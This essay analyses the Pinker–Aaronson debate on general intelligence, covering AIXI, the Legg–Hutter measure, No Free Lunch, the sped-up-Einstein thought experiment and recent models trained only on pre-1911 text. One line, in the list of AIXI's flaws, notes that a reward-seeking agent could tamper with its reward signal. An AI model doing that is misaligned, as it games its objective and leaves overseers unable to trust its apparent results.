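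Aaronson also supposed, for the sake of argument, that every AI would have a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a hit romantic comedy. If machines could outdo the best people at any such goal, given enough training data, then they could do all intellectual and creative work better than people. It would then matter little whether one machine or a thousand gadgets did it all.

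### AIXI, a model of ideal behaviour

To support his charge that general intelligence is meaningless, Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined "a normative model of what general intelligence would consist of". A normative model describes what an ideal agent should do, rather than what people or existing machines do. He added that even Alan Turing had replaced the question with that of whether a machine can fool an observer in conversation.

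There was in fact such a model, and it was more than twenty years old. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and called it AIXI. In this model, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It doesn't know the rules of its environment. At each turn, AIXI chooses an action as follows:

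1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
3. For each plan it could follow, it calculates the total future reward under each program, up to some time limit, and takes the average using these weights.
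4. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and begins again.

Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one has paid out five times in a row. "The left lever always pays" and "the left lever pays five times and then stops" both fit the evidence. The program for the second hypothesis is longer because it has to include the number five and an instruction to stop. If it is six bits longer, AIXI gives it 1/64 as much weight. Unless the right lever looks very promising, AIXI pulls the left one again.

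AIXI satisfies all three of Pinker's premises. It uses information to reach a goal in an environment, its reward comes from outside, and it starts without knowing the laws of its world. Yet its single rule covers every environment that a program can describe, so Pinker's premises do not logically imply that every goal and environment needs its own intelligence.

However, nobody can build AIXI. The calculation involves every possible program, and no computer can work out in general which programs will ever produce an output. John Lawrence Aspden, who raised AIXI in reply to Pinker under Aaronson's first post, admitted this but said he would be stunned if there were no workable approximations. Kosoy was more cautious. Even if programs are limited to n bits, there are about 2^n of them, or more than 10^30 when n is 100, and there is no efficient way to check them all against the evidence.

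Kosoy listed four other problems with Hutter's approach:

- It doesn't properly account for limits on computing power.
- It assumes that the true environment is among the programs that the agent considers. A world that contains another AIXI would not be, because no program can compute what AIXI does.
- It looks for the simplest account of the agent's own observations, which may not be the simplest account of the world.
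- It allows only goals that depend on what the agent observes. An agent that wants a high reward signal could do just as well by tampering with the signal.

She didn't think these problems were insurmountable. The main question for her was whether a set of hypotheses could be rich enough to describe the world but limited enough for a real machine to learn from, and she suspected that deep learning might already use something like this.

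Pinker's claim that no normative model existed was therefore wrong as he stated it. He could still press his demand for a mechanism, because AIXI describes what an ideal agent would choose but gives no practical way to choose it. Aaronson questioned whether the debate needed a definition so early. He compared people who want an exact definition of intelligence before discussing it to new graduate students, who often expect research to begin with clear definitions. In his experience, research is more likely to end with them.

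### A score over all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same idea into a measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The agent's score is its performance in every environment added together, with simple environments counting most. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

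This directly answers Pinker's first step. Legg and Hutter agreed that performance depends on the goal and the environment, so they included all goals and environments and added up the results. But the weights introduce a new problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short.

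Jan Leike and Hutter showed how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). In a simple illustration, agent A scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 5 bits long on one reference machine, and 5 and 2 bits long on another.

| | Lengths 2 and 5 | Lengths 5 and 2 |
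|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.228 | 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.153 | 0.5 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.241 |

Neither agent has changed, but A is more intelligent on one machine and B is on the other.

Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates them, so switching computers can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by at most the length of the interpreter. But each bit of difference halves or doubles the environment's weight. The three-bit difference in the example changes a weight by a factor of eight, and a real interpreter may be hundreds or thousands of bits long.

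Leike and Hutter proved a much stronger result than this example. For any behaviour that a program can produce, there is a reference machine on which it gets close to the highest possible score. For example, to favour doing nothing, one can design a machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any agent that acts never gets a reward again. Those worlds dominate the sum, so doing nothing scores close to the maximum. An AIXI that uses this machine for its weights will also do nothing, so it will never discover that acting is harmless in its actual world.

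Their result supports something close to Pinker's position, because nobody can rank agents across all environments without first deciding which environments matter, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. But the ranking of A and B changed only because each was better at something. An agent that scored 0.95 in both environments would beat them both on either machine. No agent can have such an advantage across all computable environments, since for any behaviour, some environment rewards it above the alternatives. Still, an AI might well be better than people at nearly all the intellectual work they do, which is what Aaronson meant by a superintelligence. People could recognise such an AI without agreeing on the weights, except perhaps for the few tasks where humans were still ahead.

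### No Free Lunch

Some of Pinker's supporters thought the No Free Lunch theorems proved that general intelligence is impossible. David Wolpert published these theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. They concern programs that learn from examples or search for solutions. In the version for learning, every method does equally well on average across all possible problems, counting only cases the program has not yet seen.

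Three days of weather show why. If each day is either wet or dry, there are eight possible sequences. One forecaster sees the first two days and always predicts that the third will be like the second. Another always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight sequences, so if all eight are equally likely, each has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true of any other rule for predicting the third day from the first two, because each pair of days is followed by a wet day in one sequence and a dry day in another.

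*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* makes the same point with a secret table of numbers that someone filled in by rolling a die. Learning some of the entries does not help to guess the others.

Nolan used the theorem to support Pinker. If no method is better than any other in general, a method can only be better for certain goals in certain environments, which is close to Pinker's fourth step. Nolan also cited an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and argued that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

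Aaronson replied that he had heard people bring up the theorem at least 50 times in 25 years and had never found it helpful. It treats all possible worlds as equally likely, and hardly anyone cares how an algorithm does under that assumption. The real world is highly structured, and how well an algorithm exploits that structure is what matters. He added that human brains would not work without that structure either. In the weather example, suppose that each day has a 70% chance of being like the day before. The forecaster who predicts no change is then right 70% of the time, and the other 30%.

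For a more formal version of his reply, Aaronson referred to Legg's doctoral thesis, which gives simpler environments more weight, as in the Legg–Hutter measure. This weighting allows one agent to be better than another, because every agent would score the same if all environments counted equally.

The theorem does imply that for any predictor, including a general learner, there are worlds that defeat it. A commenter under *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* described one, in which a method predicts a sequence of ones and zeros and each digit is always the one the method considers less likely. The method's predictions are then wrong every time, but people don't live in a world designed to contradict them.

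The theorem also puts no useful limit on how capable a machine could be. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes an AI that does the work of the world's whole research community, then one that does what that community could do if every researcher were a thousand times faster and able to copy themselves at will. Both would be consistent with the theorem.

It still partly supports Pinker, because a learner succeeds only if its built-in assumptions fit its surroundings, so no intelligence works everywhere. But the assumptions can be very broad, for example that objects stay where they are unless something moves them, or that the same causes usually have the same effects. Driving, cooking and physics all rely on these. A learner that suits the real world may therefore suit a great many of the goals anyone could pursue in it.

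### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, whose essay Nolan had cited for Pinker's side, had already published a definition that shares much of Pinker's reasoning but still allows intelligence to be more or less general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he agreed that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and he saw no point in trying to measure it across all conceivable ones. But he thought that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a program almost any amount of skill at a particular task by writing the solution into it or supplying enough training data, so a program's excellent chess may show only how intelligent its programmers were.

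Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a specified range of tasks. The calculation takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had already met. If two programs start with the same knowledge and both reach 90% on a new type of puzzle, one after three examples and the other after three million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. To compare machines with people, Chollet proposed tasks that assume only the basic knowledge people seem to have from birth or very early childhood. He drew on Spelke's work to identify that knowledge and designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC for the comparison.

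By this criterion, Gauthier's basketball player has a measurable advantage over a playbook, because the playbook contains strategies for one game while the player can learn another fairly quickly. The criterion also specifies goals and an environment, as Pinker demanded, though it covers a whole range of them at once. It does not assume omniscience, since a system that knew everything would have nothing to learn.

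By Chollet's standard, Pinker's comparison between the child and GPT-3 matters for engineering as well as for the study of the mind. A machine that needs more than a thousand times as much language as a child is an inefficient learner, even if it ends up with similar skills. Defenders of GPT-3 could point out that, once trained, it often picked up a new task from a few dozen examples in the prompt. Under Chollet's definition, GPT-3 would get some credit for that, but the hundreds of billions of words it had already read would count against it, and many of those "new" tasks may have appeared in them.

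## June 2022: Aaronson's Einstein running a thousand times faster

In his reply to Pinker's essay, Aaronson offered an example instead of a definition of this kind. He described a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Aaronson wrote that, given all the information about physics that Einstein had in 1904, the machine would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

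Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, in 1905, and general relativity, which extends it to gravity, in 1915. These times follow from the speed-up, since at a thousand times the speed, a year of thought takes just under nine hours and ten years take less than four days. In a year the machine would do a thousand years of thinking without aging.

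The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly everyone would call such a machine superintelligent.
2. If thinking is computation, a computer could produce Einstein's thoughts, if necessary by simulating his brain neuron by neuron.
3. If a computer can run the simulation at all, a better one can run it a thousand times faster.
4. So something that plainly counts as a superintelligence is possible, and whether anyone can build one is a question for engineers.

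Aaronson used the sped-up Einstein the way mathematicians often use a single example, however impractical, to prove that something exists. He didn't expect anyone to reach AGI by copying brains. It is too late to copy Einstein's, because the pathologist who removed it used warm formaldehyde, when cold formaldehyde might have preserved the structure. Aaronson also allowed that the machine might be thousands of years away, or that AI research might so far have made no progress toward it.

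Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, and imagined them working with thousands of copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. He thought they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, leaving people little to do beyond understanding and carrying out their ideas.

A commenter, James Cross, noticed a gap in the original example. At sixteen, Einstein imagined travelling at the speed of light with a mirror in front of him and wondered whether he would see his reflection, but no physics library of 1904 contained that memory. Aaronson answered that a neuron-by-neuron simulation would have it. This is right, but it means his example combines two machines. The four steps support the one that copies Einstein's brain, but not the one that merely receives the physics of 1904.

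### Whether only uncomputable physics could block the argument

In the comments, Aaronson wrote that people must either concede that a superintelligent computer is possible in principle or accept something like the view of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, and that "there is no third option." Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so they must be doing something no computer can do. He suggests that microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, use undiscovered physical laws that no computer could simulate.

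Another commenter, Cross, thought a digital computer might become superintelligent without being conscious, and pointed out that simulated rain isn't wet. Aaronson borrowed his answer from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which says that simulated multiplication is multiplication. Consciousness makes little difference to Aaronson's example, because the example depends only on what the simulation writes, such as general relativity in four days.

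David Pearce thought it did make a difference. He claimed that conscious experience is useful because it binds separate sensations into one scene, and that brains do this through quantum effits that ordinary computers lack. Aaronson replied that nobody has any idea how such effects could last longer than picoseconds at the scales that seem to matter for thought. If they did, he added, people would just have to ask whether a quantum computer could be conscious.

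A more serious possibility is that simulating a brain would take too much computation. Bill Benzon, another commenter, wrote that more than a hundred chemicals carry signals between neurons, so a simulation might have to track their concentrations at every connection. Aaronson agreed that this sounded "horrendous", but put the burden of proof on anyone who thought it required something uncomputable. That does not settle whether the simulation is practical, because a computable problem can still take too long to solve. If the brain relied on large-scale quantum effects of the ordinary kind, a conventional computer could simulate it in principle, but the known methods might take longer than the age of the universe.

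There is no good evidence that brains work this way, and transistors switch at least a million times faster than neurons fire, so a thousandfold speed-up isn't an outlandish assumption. The third step still needs a simulation to be both possible and affordable. Aaronson would call the cost an engineering problem. But if the laws of physics ruled out every affordable method, calling it that would overstate what engineers could achieve.

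A commenter called OhMyGoodness objected that small errors in the starting state of a simulated brain would grow over time. They would, and the simulated Einstein would diverge from the historical one, as a simulated storm diverges from the real one. This doesn't defeat the argument, because the simulation only has to be as good a physicist as Einstein.

Pinker instead accepted for the sake of argument that the machine could exist, but denied that it would clearly be a superintelligence, which is an objection to the first step. Aaronson's two options don't cover this position because they concern only whether the machine is possible. Elsewhere in the thread, though, Aaronson wrote that if someone agreed that the scenario would plausibly happen but wouldn't call it superintelligence, the remaining disagreement was about a choice of words and didn't interest him much.

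### Teaching a network physics

Pinker began his response by objecting that AI research was not moving towards an artificial Einstein. Nobody was mapping the connections in Einstein's brain. Einstein thought by picturing physical situations and working with equations, whereas Pinker thought the AI of 2022 would learn physics from billions of problems and their solutions, in the hope that a network would absorb the statistical patterns.

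This fails as an objection to the existence argument, because Aaronson had already said that real AI would probably not work by imitating people. But it was a fair description of language models in 2022, and Aaronson agreed with part of it. He wrote in the comments that training GPT-3 and DALL-E had already used almost all the text and images on the internet. He expected original work in mathematics and science to require new ways to train models on less data, perhaps self-training like that of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He didn't know whether adjusting the existing methods would be enough.

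AI companies have since done some of what each man described. They use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also pay experts to help train models. One of these experts, a theoretical physicist, wrote *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) and has worked for leading AI laboratories, teaching models to reason through problems in mathematics and physics and to judge arguments.

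### "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein"

Pinker next objected that Einstein's brilliance didn't extend to everything. He mentioned Einstein's resistance to quantum mechanics and his belief that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell, another genius, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons until it submitted to such a government. A machine that produced advice like this in seconds would be no wiser than a person who took years to reach it. Pinker concluded that brilliance is "an engineered system that does particular things in particular ways", and that running it faster does not turn it into a general power.

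Mateus Araújo replied in the comments that a superintelligence doesn't have to be perfect in every field, and that he would be satisfied with one that found both theories of relativity in a couple of hours. But a single fast physicist would not meet the usual definition of superintelligence, because he would not surpass the best people in most other fields. So Pinker's objection succeeds against a sped-up Einstein by himself, but it is much weaker against the group, as Joshua Zelinsky pointed out, because Aaronson had included people with very different talents.

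Einstein's own career also offers some evidence of how he would have used more time. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a physicist's response to the debate, described his life as an experiment that had already run for 76 years. After about two decades of extraordinary work, Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics and made no useful progress that the physicist knew of. Aaronson had specified an Einstein at his peak, but the physicist doubted that age was to blame. He thought Einstein's background, temperament and interests happened to suit the problems he solved, but later led him towards a theory that was never going to work. The physicist expected that, given a thousand years, "the well would eventually run dry".

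Aaronson accepted that Einstein, given a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, might achieve little more than he did in life, but he called this a radical position that nobody should treat as the default. Einstein's career can't settle the matter, because he worked on unification without the discoveries about particles made after his death, which Aaronson's version would have. Still, the lack of results in the real Einstein's later decades makes it unsafe to assume that a thousand years of his thought would produce a hundred times as much discovery as his best ten years.

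### A faster search through possible theories

Pinker also argued, on mathematical grounds, that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so speeding up the search by a constant factor makes hardly any difference. A thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time it took to find the right theory.

To see why, suppose that a scientist writes each theory as a string of n bits. There are 2^n such strings, so each extra bit doubles the number of theories to check. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a scientist who works a thousand times faster can check theories almost exactly ten bits longer in the same time. If an ordinary scientist could check every theory of up to 50 bits in a career, the fast one could reach 60, and a theory of 200 bits would be far out of reach for both. John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter, objected that the search would still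 run a thousand times faster. He was right too, but a search that would take impossibly long usually still would at that speed.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". No scientist searches blindly, and his example started with a simulation of Einstein's brain, which already included Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and then sped it up. He could have imagined a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might turn out to be impossible.

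How much the speed-up helps depends on how many bits the shortcuts leave undecided. Suppose that Einstein can examine one candidate theory a day:

| Bits left undecided | Candidates | Einstein | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.8 years | 1 day |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2,900 years | 2.9 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2.9 million years | 2,900 years |

With 20 bits left, a search that no person could finish becomes a three-year project, but with 30, the faster machine would still need nearly three thousand years. So Aaronson was right to reject Pinker's calculation for problems like relativity, where Einstein's shortcuts worked well. The calculation applies again once the shortcuts stop working, as they apparently did with the unified theory. More speed also doesn't help someone find an answer if they are searching in the wrong place.

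The distinction between shortcuts and plain searching isn't quite as sharp as either man made it sound. A commenter called JimV described Einstein's Zurich notebook, in which Einstein tried one mathematical approach to gravity after another without success until someone directed him to Bernhard Riemann's geometry. Faster thinking would have shortened the failed attempts, but the hint about Riemann was a shortcut that came from someone else.

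### Waiting for experiments

In his last objection, Pinker wrote, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." He argued that scientists can't find every answer by thinking. They have to build particle accelerators, launch space probes and run clinical trials, which produce data only as fast as the world allows. The results then determine which theories are worth exploring.

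A short formula shows how much waiting matters. Let w be the share of a project that scientists spend waiting for the physical world, and let k be the factor by which they speed up their thinking. The waiting still takes w, while the thinking shrinks from 1 − w to (1 − w)/k. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. With k = 1,000, it gives:

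| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| One half | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 9.9 |
| One hundredth | 91 |

S cannot exceed 1/w, however large k becomes. If half the time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thought would only double the overall speed.

Aaronson had partly anticipated the point. His simulated Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would have to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for the results. General relativity illustrates this. According to Science 2.0, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, so Einstein's theory could pass that test immediately. But testing whether the Sun bends starlight by the amount he predicted required a solar eclipse, and astronomers made that observation in 1919, three and a half years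 after he completed the theory. A sped-up Einstein would have had to wait just as long, and it would have felt to him like 3,500 years.

Still, he could have had the idea much earlier. Araújo argued that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which he dated to 1862. A sufficiently fast thinker could have found it 43 years before Einstein did, and general relativity 53 years early if thought alone could also have produced the necessary geometry. This is optimistic, because Heinrich Hertz did not detect the waves the theory predicts until the late 1880s, and before that a physicist had less reason to build on it. But it shows that w varies widely between problems. It is close to zero in pure mathematics, where AI systems had begun to produce new results by 2026, and close to one for a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

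A commenter called fred suggested that AI systems could avoid the wait by testing theories in virtual worlds. Simulation works for designing a bridge or a circuit, where people already know the relevant laws, but it can't show which of two new laws of nature is true, because a simulation follows whatever law the programmer puts in.

The formula assumes that the faster scientists run the same experiments, one after another. They might choose better ones or run many at once. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, and better planning cuts that wait to a quarter, the speed-up rises from twofold to about eightfold. Most of that gain comes from the quality of the planning, which Pinker had said mattered more than raw speed.

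### Davis's mediocre physicist and Jane Austen

In the comments, Davis offered his own thought experiment about a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Davis thought this man, sped up a thousandfold, would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He didn't think Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and suspected their IQs might have been similar. He agreed that a faster Einstein would have written the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but saw no basis for confidence about what would have come next.

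His example shows that speed doesn't create originality, but Aaronson had not claimed that it does. The example is a stronger objection to extrapolating from Einstein's past achievements. Benzon developed this objection with an analogy to diamonds, which miners find mostly in a rock called kimberlite. A robot that digs a thousand times faster than a miner is very valuable in kimberlite and nearly worthless in Vermont. If good ideas are clustered in the same way, Einstein may have already found all the ones his way of thinking could reach.

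Aaronson admitted that Einstein was perhaps an unfortunate choice, because the example had led people to think he believed a lone genius could make unlimited progress. He asked Davis to imagine a community of great thinkers working at a thousand times normal speed. Each click of a button could produce another prize-worthy novel or another paper good enough for a leading computer science conference. The last people with jobs would presumably be plumbers, nurses and others whose physical work is hard to automate.

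Davis replied that he saw no reason to believe that what made Jane Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made Ramanujan exceptional. He thought it a harmful error to treat intelligence as one quantity that both had in abundance. Austen's novels also drew on a lifetime's experience. If someone had sped her up in 1813, she might have produced *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but it didn't follow that she could then have written *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*. Davis asked "So what?" about speeding up the whole community, since a film of human history would also run a thousand times faster if someone played it at that speed.

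Aaronson replied by supposing that the simulated Austen did write *Emma*, followed by a thousand unknown novels. In his scenario, literary scholars raised in a library that lacked only Austen's books judged these to be as good as the real Austen's novels, or better, without knowing which were which. This reply changed the subject, since Davis doubted that more clicks would produce such novels and Aaronson asked what would follow if they did. He had complained elsewhere in the thread that sceptics asked to imagine a machine passing the Turing test tend to list the faults of existing machines, which partly excuses the change. But his example was supposed to show that superintelligence is possible, so he can't simply assume that the simulation would write such novels.

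The community is still a better example than the single genius. 4gravitons accepted that Aaronson's argument works with a community, because a century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, and Einstein alone would not have found it in that time. New people bring different training and tastes, and some of them will be suited to problems their predecessors could not solve. A commenter called Machismo wondered whether intellects can be combined at all, since Einstein's and Ramanujan's ways of thinking might conflict. They might conflict within one mind, but universities regularly bring together people who think in incompatible ways.

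The Standard Model is a weaker precedent than it seems, because physicists needed decades of accelerator results to develop it, and a simulated community would have needed them too. Davis's film of history is also an imperfect comparison, because the experiments in the film speed up along with the scientists, whereas Aaronson's thinkers would have to wait for experiments in the real world.

By then, Aaronson thought the main issue behind the AGI debate was "the power or powerlessness of pure intellectual ability to shape the world". It seemed obvious to him that if AIs could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new kinds of fusion reactor and write masterpieces by the thousand, the future would belong more to them than to people. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for this and that Davis and Pinker had the opposite intuition. He hoped they could at least agree that civilisation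 was about to run a huge uncontrolled experiment by greatly increasing narrow problem-solving ability while leaving most other things unchanged. He suggested looking at the results within a decade.

This describes the disagreement more accurately than the dispute over definitions did. Pinker and Aaronson agreed that data matter and that thinking can achieve something without new data. They disagreed about how much each contributes, which varies between fields and which researchers can try to measure.

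### February 2020 and March 2020

Aaronson had another explanation for why people with fairly similar probabilities sounded so different. He wrote that when something new is growing fast and nobody understands it well, people respond in one of two ways, which he named after the early months of COVID-19. In "February 2020 mode", they see that simple extrapolation leads to an absurd conclusion and feel that serious thinkers have a duty to find the flaw. In "March 2020 mode", they decide the extrapolation is right after all and wish they had started preparing earlier.

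Aaronson thought February was often a better mode than March, at least for outsiders. His examples were disease outbreaks that fizzle out and the Y2K bug, a date-handling fault that many people expected to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000. A commenter, Daniel Reeves, objected that Y2K may have seemed harmless because programmers had prepared for it. Aaronson argued that only a month separates the two modes, and that a single argument or example can move someone from one to the other. He placed himself at around 26 February.

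Pinker considered the comparison between a pandemic and AI unhelpful. The number of infected people can grow exponentially, but he denied that intelligence grows in a similar way. In his view, intelligence was not a substance that a system could have more or less of.

A virus can spread exponentially because each infected person infects others. If everyone passes it to two more people, the number of new cases doubles with every round of infection, and doctors can count the cases. AI had no such mechanism in 2022. Companies made models larger by spending more money, and Barak's graphs showed modest gains from each tenfold increase in size. The nearest equivalent would be AI that makes AI better, which could then improve it further. A commenter on Aaronson's side, lewikee, described this as a kind of chemical explosion, but nobody had built such an AI.

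However, Aaronson had compared people's reactions to the two events and had not said that intelligence spreads like a virus. He also cited the internet, which many people underestimated even though it involved no infection. Pinker's objection therefore applies to anyone who infers explosive progress from the analogy, but it does little to weaken Aaronson's explanation of the difference in rhetoric. A separate weakness of that explanation is that people can tell only after the event whether they were in the right mode.

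### A country of geniuses

In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, based a detailed forecast on a very similar picture. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, and he summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

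Amodei's picture is close to Aaronson's community, but he spent much more time on the limits. He asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing from economics, where the marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. He named five things that could hold back even very intelligent systems:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow
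- a lack of data
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them unpredictable
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change
- the laws of physics

Amodei illustrated the lack of data with an example Pinker could have used. Particle physicists are already very clever, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent ones would do drastically better with the same accelerator data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

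Amodei forecast that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This is a tenfold speed-up, even though the AI would think up to a hundred times faster and have millions of copies. By the formula for waiting, thinking a hundred times faster speeds up the work tenfold if about 9% of it is waiting. That is a very low share for biology, which relies on cell cultures and long clinical trials. Amodei did not derive his figure this way. He agreed with Pinker that the world limits the pace of progress, but expected intelligence to find ways around some of the delays over time, for example through better measurements and more effective drugs, whose benefits a trial can detect sooner.

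Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that such geniuses were on the way. He thought AI developers were training and testing models to be A+ students who can answer every question, when breakthroughs come from someone who "sees and questions what everyone else missed". He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training, make bold proposals from tiny hints and ask questions that open up new research. He suggested, for example, testing how a model approaches a recent discovery that it can't yet know about, as a modern equivalent of special relativity.

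### Models that have never read about relativity

Researchers have also started to try this with relativity itself, which is close to Aaronson's idea of giving a machine the physics of 1904. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he predicted that an AI would pass within the next decade.

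Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting current models to write as people of the past did not produce convincing results. Some outputs even included a disclaimer about being unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old texts helped, but readers could still tell the output from real writing of the period. Only training a model on old texts from the start guaranteed that it had no later knowledge. The paper's example of such a model, GPT-1914, was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914 and was about as capable as a GPT-2 model.

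The most direct attempt at relativity so far comes from Michael Hla, an independent researcher. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in Nature, describes Hla's model, Machina Mirabilis, which he trained only on data from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of physical effects already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity, in which a person in a closed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space.

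The model occasionally wrote something striking. On the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it failed in most cases. According to Zhang, it mainly imitated the style of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Hla's prompts made the task easier than Einstein's. Someone who knew the answer had already chosen the important puzzles from the thousands in nineteenth-century physics, and the lift was one of Einstein's key ideas. This help makes the failure more informative, but it would have made a success harder to interpret.

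On the other hand, models of this kind are tiny. *GPT-1905*, a version with a later cut-off, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, according to its published description. Its training data covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which Einstein also knew, but not special relativity. GPT-3 had over fifty times as many parameters, and smaller versions of it about the size of *GPT-1905* could barely do arithmetic, so a model this small is unlikely to reinvent the theory of gravity.

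*Introducing talkie*, by Nick Levine and colleagues, presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It can't be used to test whether a model could discover relativity, because its training data includes both special and general relativity. Willison reported that the team asked whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity, and that it measured how surprising events after 1930 are to its own model. But some later knowledge had got into the training data. Zhang writes that the model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s, and that old documents often have wrong dates or digitisation errors.

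A leak of this kind could ruin the relativity experiment, because one misdated textbook might contain the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks using a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how well a model predicts text about each event, and they also ask it questions about the events. Models with a historical cut-off were worse at predicting text about events from around that date onwards. The answers to the questions are harder to interpret, because a model that can't answer questions about events after 1913 may be free of leaks or may just be bad at recalling events. The researchers therefore first need to check that it can answer questions about earlier events.

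In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would fail even without these practical problems. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction generalises from many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein described this last step as a jump from experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity's consequences from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein could not have found those assumptions by induction, because he had too little data, or by deduction, because they were his starting point. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump and proposes giving AI a world model that draws on sight and other senses and behaves as the physical world does.

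This is close to what Pinker had written about Einstein's way of thinking. But the argument still rests on one historical case, and "structurally incapable" is a very strong claim. No experiment has shown that a large language model cannot make such a jump, and Einstein himself put the lift example into words, which suggests that at least part of the jump can be expressed in text.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues found related evidence with a model that had plenty of data. As Zhang describes it, they gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system. This supports Pinker's suspicion that a network can learn the patterns in many physics problems without finding the principle behind them.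 However, the model was specialised for orbits, so the result may not apply to systems that have also learned from people's explanations.

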